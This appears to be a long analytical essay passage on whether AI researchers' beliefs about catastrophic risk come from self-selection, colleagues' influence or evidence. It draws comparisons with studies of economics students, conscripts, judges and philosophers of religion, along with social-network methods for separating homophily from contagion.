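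The two sides disagreed more about the longer term. As the table shows, both expected very capable AI this century and gave fairly similar chances of a terrible outcome within a thousand years. But the sceptics thought AI would take centuries to displace humanity, while the concerned participants thought about two decades.

This reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many large mammals. They also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps, but the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. This resembles the case in which Elga's students apply different standards of reasoning perfectly. If two people disagree about what counts as evidence, exchanging more of it may not resolve their disagreement.

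The small movement doesn't prove that the sceptics were stubborn. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher, because her present estimate would then have to be above 0.1%. So even an open-minded sceptic should expect most new information to leave her estimate very low. The sceptics also didn't think such a number was a reason for complacency. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

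Experts in other fields don't often give up their theories under these conditions either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change and 24% reported none. The other 41% gave more complicated answers, for instance that each theory had evolved a little.

The way Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants also made large changes less likely. People already persuaded by the usual arguments could not join as sceptics, and the concerned participants had heard most of the usual objections before. The project therefore measured how much further argument moves people who have already taken a side. It is much weaker evidence of how the arguments affect a 20-year-old computing student hearing them for the first time, when they may have their largest effect.

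### Arguments, facts and years of work

The sceptics in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration spent time on the safety researchers' arguments and could repeat them, but were not persuaded. This is evidence against one simple explanation of the gap, that safety researchers know arguments that would persuade any thoughtful person who took the time to understand them.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics usually gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems might persuade them. Some of Field's participants criticised their readings on similar grounds. One dismissed a passage as having "no evidence", and another objected that it drew conclusions about the future by extending a line on a graph.

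*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, supports the idea that facts matter more than persuasive talk. An AI system tried to change believers' minds, and it was much less effective when it had to do so without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people in advance that it would try to persuade them. A similar experiment on AI risk could compare a conversation that presents test results with an equally long and friendly one that doesn't, which would supply the comparison group that Gates's interviews lacked. The effect might be smaller, though, because there are not yet any established facts about an AI takeover, as there are about the moon landing.

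New facts about AI have kept emerging since 2023, and between 2025 and 2026 superforecasters moved towards the experts on how large AI's effect on society will be. We can't compare this shift directly with the tiny one in the adversarial collaboration, which concerned a different question. But it shows that forecasters could still change their views after arguments had barely moved them as a group.

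The effect of experience is harder to test. The sceptics' 80 hours equal two weeks of full-time work, while five years on a safety team is about 10,000 hours. In that time, a researcher may have trained models that behaved in ways she didn't intend, or watched several promising safety methods fail. Much of what she learned may be difficult to put into an argument, and a superforecaster could understand everything she said without acquiring her sense of which problems are hard. A computer scientist who spent those years getting unreliable systems to work may have an equally strong sense that the danger is remote, and neither could pass that experience on in a video call. But both also spent those years among colleagues, most of whom probably already agreed with them.

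## Testing whether colleagues change minds

If everyone on a safety team is worried about AI, the members may have persuaded one another, or they may have joined because they were already worried. The same doubt applies to friendships within the team. A newcomer who has lunch with the three most worried people in the office and then becomes more worried may have chosen them because they already thought the way she did. Sociologists call this tendency to seek out like-minded people homophily.

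Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Suppose Ian jumps just after his friend Joey. Joey's example may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends because they both love thrills, in which case Ian might have jumped anyway. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Restraining Joey would have kept Ian from jumping only if Joey's example was the cause.

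Two colleagues who both become alarmed in the week a powerful model comes out may be reacting to the model rather than to each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this problem environmental confounding, in which people who know each other also share surroundings that affect them both.

### Three researchers and a paper

Ana, Ben and Chloe are hypothetical AI researchers who all put the risk of catastrophe at 8%. Ana and Ben are friends, and Chloe knows neither of them. By the first survey, Ana has moved to 18%. A year later Ben is at 18% too, while Chloe is still at 8%. Ben seems to have followed Ana.

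But suppose Ana and Ben became friends because they both take long theoretical arguments seriously, which Chloe doesn't. A theoretical paper about AI risk came out before the first survey. Ana read it at once and Ben read it months later, and it would have moved him to 18% even if he had never met her. Chloe read it and wasn't persuaded. The survey answers and the friendship are the same in both stories, so we can't determine which story is true by analyzing those data.

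Shalizi and Thomas prove a general version of this. Ana's first answer is evidence of her taste for theory, her friendship with Ben makes it likely that he shares it, and his taste for theory predicts his later answer. Her first answer therefore predicts his second one even if she had no influence on him. Comparing Ben with people who gave the same first answer, as Chloe did, doesn't solve this, and neither does adding more people like her to the data.

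The false effect can be large. Suppose half of all researchers take theory seriously and will add 10 points to their estimate when they read the paper, while the other half will add nothing. Friends share this trait 80% of the time. Among people who haven't read the paper yet, those whose friend read it and became more worried will gain 8 points on average when they read it. Those whose friend read it and didn't change their estimate will gain 2. Having a newly worried friend seems to add 6 points, even though the friends haven't influenced each other.

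One-sided friendships can seem to show influence even where there is none. Suppose a junior researcher names a senior one as a friend, but the senior researcher doesn't name her. If her views follow the senior researcher's more closely than the reverse, we might infer influence. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Friends tended to share a hidden trait, and people preferred to name friends who were near the middle of the range on it. People seemed to follow the friends they named more closely than the reverse in about 77% of the 5,000 simulations, when a sound test would have shown this in about half.

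They also found a problem with studies that ignore friendships. In another simulation, people of two types chose between two options by tossing a coin, then repeatedly copied a random friend. Since most friends were of the same type, a person's type soon predicted their choice, and during one run the link reversed. This weakens the evidence for selection from AE Studio's survey, in which alignment researchers' personalities and values predicted their positions on alignment questions. The researchers may have brought those positions with them into the field, but copying among friends with similar personalities could have produced the same link.

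### Following friendships and opinions together

The problem goes away if we can measure the hidden traits that shape either people's friendships or their opinions. Steglich, Snijders and Pearson (2010), in *Dynamic Networks and Behavior*, developed a statistical model for repeated measurements of friendships and behaviour. They illustrated it with three surveys of friendship and substance use among pupils at a school in the West of Scotland from 1995 to 1997.

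The model uses the order of events. Two friends who both smoke may have become friends before the second one started, or after they both smoked. The surveys miss most of the changes that happen between one survey and the next, so the model treats the gap as a series of small steps. In each step one pupil can add or drop a friend, or smoke a little more or less, and the chance of each change depends on the current friendships and behaviour. Researchers then estimate how strongly pupils prefer friends like themselves, and how strongly their smoking shifts towards that of their friends, by finding the values that best reproduce the changes between surveys.

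This works only if the model's mathematical form is about right and, as Shalizi and Thomas point out, if the measured characteristics include everything that affects both friendships and behaviour. Ana and Ben were already friends when Ben changed his mind, so the model would attribute the change to Ana's influence unless the survey had also measured their taste for theory. The standard version also requires behaviour to be measured in a few ordered levels. A study of AI researchers would have to sort risk estimates into bands, such as below 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 20% and above 20%, and would miss changes within a band.

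Friends don't become more alike, or choose each other for being alike, on every question. *Neither influence nor selection* followed students' social ties and political orientation over time and found evidence of neither.

Shalizi and Thomas mention another approach, by Elwert and Christakis, which adds a comparison with someone who could not have influenced the person being studied. Suppose researchers' estimates of AI risk have a correlation of 0.5 with the earlier estimates of colleagues at the next desk, and 0.35 with those of people they have never met, whom the same managers hired for the same kind of work in another city. The 0.35 reflects how similar such people are anyway, and the remaining 0.15 is presumably influence. The comparison is fair only if the researchers were as similar to the strangers as to their neighbours when they joined.

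### Assigned roommates

A simpler solution is to have someone else choose who spends time together. The political scientist Logan Strother and his colleagues surveyed 1,641 first-year students at two large American universities in August, before term began, and again the following spring. The universities had assigned the students' rooms, taking account of preferences such as location and smoking (Ellwood 2021, *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time*). *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother 2021) calls the assignment "quasi-random". Each student described their politics with one of five labels, from far left to far right.

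Of the students, 76% chose the same label both times. But a student's label in the spring was related to the roommate's label in August, even after the researchers adjusted for the student's own starting point. Times Higher Education's *Share a room and, in time, politics too* reports that more than three-quarters of students whose roommate had different politics didn't change, and that more than three-quarters of those who did change moved towards the roommate. If we treat both figures as exactly three-quarters, out of 100 such students about 19 moved towards their roommate, 6 moved away and 75 didn't change.

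Some of that imbalance would appear even if roommates had no influence. A far-left student whose roommate has different politics must have a roommate to her right, and she can't move further left. If she ticks a different box in the spring just because her mood has changed, she will count as having moved towards her roommate. The adjusted comparison is better evidence because it tests whether students who started with the same politics ended up with different politics depending on whom they lived with. It also found an effect, which the paper's title describes as "modest but significant". The data cover only one year, 2009–10.

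AI researchers could be harder or easier to influence than these students. An established researcher has usually thought about AI for longer than an 18-year-old has thought about politics. But members of a safety team discuss AI every day, while roommates can go months without discussing politics, and a newcomer to the team may have ten colleagues who agree with each other, rather than one roommate.

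Randomly assigning who meets whom also doesn't show how people influence each other. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials of social policy, describes a similar study of roommates at a large state university. White students assigned Black roommates were more supportive of affirmative action. They may have wanted to get on with their roommates, which would be socialization. They may also have discovered something about their roommates' lives that bears on whether the policy is fair, which would be learning. Random assignment rules out homophily but leaves both explanations possible.

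### The culture of AI safety

Studies of the AI safety community describe how its members meet and exchange ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how people in the field develop and maintain a shared way of producing knowledge. They analysed four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other, so that moral convictions and factual claims become closely linked.

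They introduce the community through an imagined computing student looking for like-minded people. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about AI and decides to work on reducing its risks. She ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers from the same forums in her spare time.

Every explanation in this report except selective exit could apply to her. She was looking for like-minded people from the start, then read arguments, and did so among people who already accepted them. Even with an accurate description of the community, we can't tell what she would have believed if she had read the same book alone.

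People who build the field approve of many of the same institutions. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists university groups, workshops, shared offices and grants, and notes that a university group can greatly increase how many students enter the field. A commenter on the EA Forum post *The case for AI safety capacity building work* was struck by how often personal encouragement at in-person events had mattered in people's stories. Critics and insiders therefore largely agree that personal contact brings people into AI safety, but this doesn't show whether it also changes their beliefs about the risk.

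Money connects these institutions too. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, expanded the community in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt. The community survived, but other funders remained, so its survival doesn't show that its beliefs were independent of the money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), perhaps the best known of these funders, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in the online publication Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had little to gain by criticizing the field's dependence on a few donors.

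Transformer also reports that many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues and partners in the same few offices. Many of them publish on the AI Alignment Forum, where even professional alignment researchers need the trust of existing members to join. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

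These conditions favor socialization, but they don't show that it happens. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a neural network) is misguided. He attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, researchers who don't depend on either group should be less enthusiastic than equally knowledgeable people who do. His disagreement shows that a prominent person in the field can reject a popular idea, but a student who needs a grant may find that harder.

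### Why the field built its own venues

Defenders of the field can reply that its researchers had to discuss their work elsewhere because reviewers wouldn't take it seriously. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Defenders can also point to how slow formal publication is. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Other machine-learning researchers also post papers online before peer review.

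This is a good explanation of why the venues exist, but it isn't evidence that they work well, because a forum founded for sensible reasons can still reward agreement. Some academics in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. If that is true, the field has missed some existing knowledge by being separate, whatever the effect on its members' opinions about risk.

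Another reply is that safety researchers disagree too much to be victims of groupthink. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The mistakes that interviewees commonly saw in the field included being too insular and not thinking independently enough.

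The interviews probably show more disagreement than the field usually does, because the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and asked them to set aside what others thought. But nobody from MIRI took part, which removed one distinctive set of views, and everyone interviewed was at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. People can argue freely about how a disaster would happen and still believe, for social reasons, that one is likely. The disagreements are therefore real evidence against pressure to conform on the questions where people disagreed, but much weaker evidence about their shared belief.

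### Universities and AI companies

We should ask the same questions about people who build AI. The university departments that considered alignment fringe also had a culture. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A doctoral student in such a department who found the arguments for taking alignment seriously convincing had a good reason to keep quiet, whether or not those arguments were sound.

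Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic", and Transformer reports that applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. AI systems became much more capable as AI safety became more respectable, so attitudes could have changed through learning, socialization or both.

Besides colleagues, a company's review of papers can also influence its researchers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

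This can leave outsiders too reassured even if they weigh the published results fairly, just as someone who encounters mostly worrying arguments can become too worried. If researchers avoid starting projects they expect reviewers to block, even the company's own staff will see a lopsided set of results.

*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a broader charge by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the special journal issue on AI and power that examined the culture of AI safety. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, a survey of published opinion would underestimate how many computer scientists are critical of the industry.

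Money can also change what people believe, even without colleagues' influence. An engineer with millions of dollars in company stock has a financial incentive to believe that AI will advance quickly and turn out well. A safety researcher paid by donors worried about extinction has an incentive, though usually a much smaller one, to believe that extinction is a serious possibility. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers in companies and universities gave the same median probability of extinction, which suggests that company money doesn't have a large effect on that belief. This isn't conclusive, because people who went into industry may have been more worried to begin with and then been reassured by their jobs.

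### Predictions that separate evidence from colleagues

If socialization is strong, researchers' views should move toward their team's even when everyone has the same evidence. Suppose a company takes newcomers who put the risk at 20% and assigns half of them to a team that averages 30% and the other half to a team that averages 10%. Everyone reads the same internal results. If the two halves are at 26% and 14% a year later, their colleagues have moved them 12 points apart.

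Even that could be learning, because a newcomer may reasonably think that experienced colleagues know more than she does. We could check by showing her the opinions of equally experienced researchers at another company. If her opinion moves much less towards theirs, her colleagues' knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers educated in Asia gave shorter timelines than those educated elsewhere. This fits the idea that colleagues change minds, since researchers everywhere can read many of the same papers. But researchers chose where to study and work, so selection could also explain the difference.

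Socialization can also change people's minds without new evidence. If newcomers to a safety team came to share its members' opinions about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), though nobody had discussed the case for it, what they had learned about AI would not explain the change well. The test needs a question on which people have encountered neither new facts nor new arguments. Many members of effective altruism, for example, shifted their focus from global poverty to catastrophic risks after they joined. The facts about poverty may have changed little, but the arguments about the distant future were probably new to many of them.

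Researchers can also run the reverse test and check whether opinions change when new evidence arrives. *From paperclips to bombs* compares how much LessWrong users wrote about abstract and tangible risks before and after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A shift towards tangible risks just after the releases would fit the idea that users learned from them. But the same shift would also appear if new users with different interests had joined, so researchers would need to look separately at people who wrote in both periods.

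Pressure from colleagues should also make private answers differ from public ones. A survey could tell a random half of a team that colleagues will see their answers and promise the other half anonymity. If people don't trust that promise, a list experiment can be used instead. Half the team sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus "I think the risk of extinction from AI is below 1%". Each person reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the average is 2.1 for the first half and 2.4 for the second, about 30% of the team agrees with the extra statement.

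A difference between public and private answers would show that people hide their opinions, not that colleagues have changed them. No difference could mean that colleagues had no effect or that they persuaded people completely. The nearest evidence for alignment researchers comes from AE Studio's survey, in which most respondents did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Evidently, they had not all adopted what they took to be the majority view. They may have misjudged their colleagues because people with longer timelines kept quiet, or because people with shorter ones wrote more.

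If colleagues sustain a belief, it should weaken when a person changes employer. A move within AI is a better test than leaving the field, because the person can still follow the research. Suppose safety researchers who give a claim a 25% probability move to product teams where the average is 5%. If their estimate falls to 12% within a year, while former colleagues reading the same papers stay at 25%, the change of employer probably mattered. If their estimate stays at 25%, their belief doesn't depend on daily contact with people who share it.

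Individual cases are only weak evidence of whether colleagues change minds. Joe Carlsmith's estimate stayed in double digits when he moved from a funder to the AI company Anthropic, but many of his new colleagues were worried too. People also choose when to move, and some may leave a team because they are already losing faith in its views. Moves that employers impose are more useful. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. We could ask the affected researchers how promising they think that work is and compare their answers with what they said before. Even if their opinion had fallen, the reason might be their new colleagues or a belief that the company had good reasons for its decision.

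## How the question was answered for economists, soldiers and judges

Hardly anyone has recorded what AI researchers believed before they entered the field. People who study other professions have often had better data. Economists, for instance, seem to give away less money than other professionals, and soldiers are more nationalistic than civilians. Either profession could attract such people or make them that way, and some studies have shown which.

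### Economics students in Zurich

In laboratory games about sharing and cooperation, economics students often act more selfishly than other students. But a student who has just learned the textbook solution to a game may treat it as an exam question. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, studied real donation decisions instead. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked each student whether they wanted to give 7 francs (about $4) to a fund that lent money to needy students and 5 francs (about $3) to one that supported foreign students. Frey and Meier obtained the decisions of 28,586 students over five semesters, from 1998 to 2001.

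Overall, 61.8% of economics students gave to at least one fund, compared with 68.7% of other students. When new students made their first decision, before their first lecture, 68.0% of economics students and 72.8% of the others gave. Nearly 5 points of the 7-point gap therefore existed before university teaching began.

The gap seemed to widen after about two years, when students who had passed their exams began the main part of their degree. After adjustments for age, sex and nationality, economics students' chance of giving fell by 6.9 points relative to other students at this stage. Two years of economics could have caused this, but many students fail those exams, and the ones who pass may have been less generous all along. The widening disappeared when Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions across semesters, which they could do for the 7,129 students who had changed their decision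 at least once.

Students who passed also had to choose between business and economics proper. In the main part of the degree, 54% of business students gave, compared with 66% of economics students. Most of that gap existed before the choice, when 61% of future business students and 73% of future economics students gave. The students who would learn the most economic theory were therefore the more generous ones. AI researchers go through a similar second selection when they choose a subfield.

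Among students who changed their decision at least once, the odds of giving rose by about half after the first semester for students of other subjects but hardly changed for economics students. Frey and Meier conclude that economics teaching had no effect, because the economics students did not become less generous. But a difference-in-differences compares the changes in the two groups, so it would count the lack of a rise among economics students as an effect. I wouldn't make much of this, since the gap between the groups in the full data narrowed slightly during the first two years.

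The choice of comparison group also mattered. Willingness to give fell more among medical and veterinary students during their studies than among economics students, so someone who compared economics students only with veterinary students might have concluded that studying economics keeps people generous.

The form is the feature most worth copying. Every student received the same question on it every semester, starting before the first lecture, and it recorded what they did. In Frey and Meier's anonymous online survey, 73% of students said they gave, but the true figure was about 68%. Either some students exaggerated or generous students were more willing to answer.

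### Students who took only a course or two

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used similar records from the University of Washington that also showed which economics courses each student had taken. Economics majors gave less than other students, but their courses did not seem to reduce their giving further. Courses did reduce giving among students in other majors. Guptara (2011) reports that an introductory microeconomics course lowered these students' likelihood of giving by 2%, and an intermediate course lowered it by 3.7% to 7.9%.

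Economics changed the people who took least of it, perhaps because the majors had absorbed the ideas before they arrived. In Zurich, students from high schools that specialized in economics were 3.9 points less likely to give, whatever they went on to study. Or the majors may have given so little to begin with that their giving could not fall much. Similarly, a course on AI risk might hardly affect students who already plan to work on it, yet change the mind of an engineer who takes it out of curiosity. A study that followed only future safety researchers would then find little or no effect.

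The donations may not have measured selfishness. According to the blog Offsetting Behaviour, the Washington students were deciding whether to fund two advocacy groups. One campaigned on consumer protection and a "fair, sustainable economy", and the other lobbied for "sensible tuition rates" and more money for colleges. A student could learn some economics, decide that such campaigns do more harm than good, and stop giving without becoming more selfish. It would be unfair to describe that kind of learning as indoctrination.

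Bauman answered, in a comment on The Big Questions' *Alas, Poor Yoram* (2011), that economics students also gave less in Zurich, where the money went to needy and foreign students. This is a good defence of the finding about majors, but it doesn't support the finding about courses, because the Zurich study found no clear effect of teaching.

### Soldiers before and after service

Students choose a degree soon after leaving school, so a university can survey them when they arrive. To survey future soldiers before they enlist, researchers have to include many people who never will. The American study Monitoring the Future does this. According to the National Academies' *Attitudes, Aptitudes, and Aspirations of American Youth* (2003), it has surveyed high-school seniors every year since 1975, with samples of roughly 14,000 to 19,000, and follows up some members of each class after they graduate.

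*Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (Bachman and colleagues, 2000) compares the high school attitudes of young men who later enlisted with those of young men who took civilian jobs. The future soldiers were already slightly more hawkish. The researchers didn't have to predict who would enlist, and the students weren't answering to a recruiter they might have wanted to impress.

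Even a survey of high-school students may come too late to measure their views before they start to absorb a military outlook. *Attitudes and opportunities* (2008) compared high-school seniors with different plans, and also surveyed new students at the US Naval Academy. It found signs of both self-selection and "anticipatory socialization", in which people take on a group's outlook before they join. For example, a boy who has wanted to be a marine since he was twelve may have spent years learning to think like one before he enlists.

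Until 2011, Germany required nearly all young men to serve, but a man who objected to carrying a weapon on grounds of conscience could apply to do civilian service instead. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, Jackson and colleagues (2012) tested young men's personalities in high school and again after their service. Those who chose the army were already less prone to worry, less open to new experiences and less agreeable, meaning less warm and cooperative.

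To measure the effect of service, Jackson's team matched 241 recruits with 628 men in civilian service whose personalities had been similar beforehand (Fradera 2012, *Be all you can be*). Two years after the first test, both groups had become more agreeable, by 0.21 standard deviations for the recruits and 0.32 for the civilians. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) The recruits were still less agreeable than the civilian group several years later, when many had gone on to university or ordinary jobs.

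The men in both groups also became more conscientious and less neurotic, by similar amounts. Someone who followed only the recruits could have credited the army with teaching them responsibility, when they had mostly just grown up. But the comparison group's experience was unusual too, so perhaps the army held back men's agreeableness, or perhaps civilian service increased it. Comparing staff at an AI company with staff at a bank would raise the same difficulty, because working at a bank can also change people.

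A smaller study found similar selection but not the same effect of service. *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) used a general survey of the German population that had tested 129 men in 2005 and 2009, with their service in between. The men who chose the army started 0.33 standard deviations lower in agreeableness than the civilians, compared with 0.29 in Jackson's data. The recruits' average then rose slightly and the civilians' fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. With so few men, the study could reliably detect a difference between the two groups' changes only if it was about half a standard deviation or more, several times what Jackson's team had found. The study therefore supports the finding about selection but provides little evidence about the effect of service.

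### When a lottery decides who serves

A lottery can remove selection altogether. Since 1849, Denmark has drawn lots to decide which of the men fit for service to call up. For *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?*, Jakobsen and Serritzlew (2026) had interviewers telephone 1,101 men from the 2000 lottery in 2015, leaving all questions about conscription until the end. Because chance had decided who was called up, the men who were called up and those who were not should have had much the same views beforehand, so the researchers did not need an earlier survey.

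About 22% of the men who escaped conscription in the lottery volunteered anyway, and only about 70% of those called up completed their service. Jakobsen and Serritzlew therefore compared everyone the lottery had called up with everyone it had not, whether or not they served. Comparing men who served with men who didn't would have reintroduced selection bias.

They found no clear effect on national attachment, trust or willingness to contribute to society, though they could not have reliably detected effects smaller than 0.15 standard deviations. Being called up raised men's interest in politics by 0.17 standard deviations and made them slightly less inclined to think that children should learn obedience.

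Ertola Navajas, Lopez Villalba and colleagues (2022), in *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, used a similar lottery in Argentina but found that conscripted men were more likely to have a military mindset, even many years later. Jakobsen and Serritzlew suggest that the results may differ because military service differed between the two countries, in which case both studies could be right. A lottery can show how one institution affected people at one time, but another army, or another AI company, may affect its members differently.

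### Judges on a two-week course

The judges' case concerns whether people change mid-career. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran two-week economics courses for American judges at a beachside hotel. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of the program. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents.

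Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed judges' decisions by comparing judges who attended in different years. A comparison with judges who never attended would have been misleading, because the two groups already differed and their decisions were already changing in different ways. Suppose one judge goes in 1980 and a colleague on the same court goes in 1984. If the first judge's rulings change after 1980 and the colleague's don't change until after 1984, the course is a likely cause.

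This would not work if judges chose which year to attend because their opinions were already shifting. But the institute admitted applicants in the order they applied, and for about a decade it had more applicants than places, so a judge who suddenly became interested in economics could not always go at once. The courts also assigned cases more or less at random, so judges couldn't take on different kinds of cases after the course.

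| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Use of economic language in written opinions | up 0.3 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | up about 16 percentage points |
| Conservative votes in cases unrelated to economics | no clear change |
| Prison sentences for crimes other than drug offences | up 8 percentage points |
| Prison sentences for drug offences | up 4 percentage points, not statistically significant |

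The votes against agencies are the most striking result, but in most versions of the analysis, judges' votes in these cases had already begun to shift in the three years before they attended the course. Ash and colleagues found that this earlier trend vanished after reasonable changes to the method, while the effect of the course remained. They still could not rule out that some judges attended because they were already becoming more conservative.

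The comparison is also limited to short-run effects, because the judge who waits until 1984 then takes the course too. And it can't show how judges who never applied would have responded.

The timing of attendance can't separate learning from socialization, because judges who took the two-week course also made new contacts over the following years. The pattern for drug crimes suggests that judges took in the content of the lectures. Milton Friedman, who taught on the course, wanted to legalize recreational drugs, and sentences rose least for drug offences. But the organizers also kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, and judges appointed by Republicans became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers.

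The judges also may not have heard a balanced set of arguments. The institute invited both liberal and conservative economists, but George Priest, who often taught there, recalled that the liberals were given safe topics, such as supply and demand.

The evidence that judges influence their colleagues is weak. A 2017 draft of the same study reported that judges began using more economic language after their colleagues had taken the course. The later version found little sign of this effect, so I would not cite the study as proof that opinions spread among colleagues.

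A large effect on individuals can also explain only a small part of a wider trend. Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, the share of conservative votes among appeals judges rose by about 20 percentage points. Ash and colleagues cautiously assume that the course added 5 points among the 40% of judges who attended. It would then account for 2 of the 20 points, or a tenth of the rise.

AI safety courses with more applicants than places could provide a similar comparison, as long as the organizers admit people in order of application. If they pick the most promising or most worried applicants first, the people left waiting are not a fair comparison group.

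### Philosophers of religion

None of these professions requires much prior conviction. Someone can study economics without any view on self-interest, and German men had to do some form of service whatever they thought of the army. Philosophy of religion is more like AI safety. It is one of the most important subjects in philosophy if God exists and, as Helen De Cruz observes, about as important as the philosophy of music or sport if not. People who believe in God therefore have more reason to enter the field, just as people who fear AI have more reason to work on making it safe.

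In *Religious disagreement*, De Cruz reports surveying 518 academic philosophers online in late 2014. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, 60.5% believed in God, compared with 15% of other philosophers. Only 17.6% of all respondents said their religious outlook had changed significantly since graduate school, so De Cruz concludes that the gap probably comes from self-selection.

The published percentages allow a rough check. About 119 respondents specialized in philosophy of religion, and about 72 of them were believers. About 32 of the believers in the whole survey reported a significant change. Even if all 32 were specialists who had not believed in God when they started, 40 of the 119 specialists, or 34%, would have started as believers, more than twice the 15% among other philosophers today.

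The gap at entry would be smaller if many of the other philosophers had lost their faith. About 59 nonbelievers reported a significant change. If all of them were former believers who worked outside philosophy of religion, 30% of the other philosophers would have started as believers, and the gap at entry would have been only 4 points instead of 45. This is very unlikely. One respondent went from "militant atheist" to "just an atheist", and the specialists must have included some people who lost their faith. But the totals alone can't rule it out, and separate figures for specialists and other philosophers would narrow the range considerably.

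The survey also relied on respondents' memories. De Cruz recruited them through philosophy blogs and a mailing list, which may have attracted people interested in religion. Half the respondents were atheists, compared with 73% in an earlier survey of philosophers at leading departments.

For *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion what had led them to the subject and how their beliefs had changed. One had become more sceptical of religion "not for any good reason. Mainly because of who my peers are." Few people would admit this about their own beliefs, and De Cruz warned that the answers would probably understate influences such as upbringing. People fail to notice some influences on them, and philosophers like to think that they follow arguments. She still concluded that such influences definitely shape philosophers' views and, more tentatively,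 that this should worry them.

De Cruz also cites experiments in which believers rated arguments for God's existence more highly than atheists did, and atheists rated arguments against it more highly. Belief can therefore affect how strong an argument seems. Some safety researchers may likewise find the arguments for AI risk convincing because they were already worried.

It would be worth asking AI researchers why they chose their specialty, as De Cruz asked philosophers, because the answers would identify those who joined AI safety for reasons unrelated to its views. De Cruz's surveys also show why it helps to ask people about their beliefs early. A record of what these philosophers believed before graduate school would have shown whether the starting gap was 4 points or 45.

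### Where AI differs

Future economists and soldiers already differed from other people when researchers first measured them. Change after entry was also common, but it depended on what was measured. In Jackson's study, recruits started 0.29 standard deviations lower in agreeableness, and service added about 0.11 to the difference, so nearly three-quarters of the combined gap came from selection. Recruits also started lower in openness, but service had no clear effect on it, so selection accounts for essentially all of that difference. The judges' course changed their votes on regulation but had no detectable effect on their votes in cases unrelated to economics.

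The share of a profession's outlook that comes from selection therefore varies. For AI researchers, selection might explain most of the gap in beliefs about risk and little of the gap in timelines, or the reverse.

A change is also harder to interpret in AI. When a man becomes less agreeable or a student stops giving 7 francs to a loan fund, neither is making or correcting a factual mistake, so these studies could measure whether people changed without judging whether they had good reason to. An estimate of AI risk is a belief that evidence can support or undermine, so a study of AI researchers has to record what evidence they saw as well as when they changed their minds.

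That evidence is changing quickly. The Zurich students faced the same two funds and the same sums every semester, whereas AI researchers and people outside the field keep seeing new systems. The judges' study had a mild version of this problem. When Ash and colleagues added judges who had never attended, the effect on economic language was no longer significant, probably because those judges had picked up economics elsewhere. In AI, a comparison group could learn so much from the news in a year that a course with a real effect would seem to have none.

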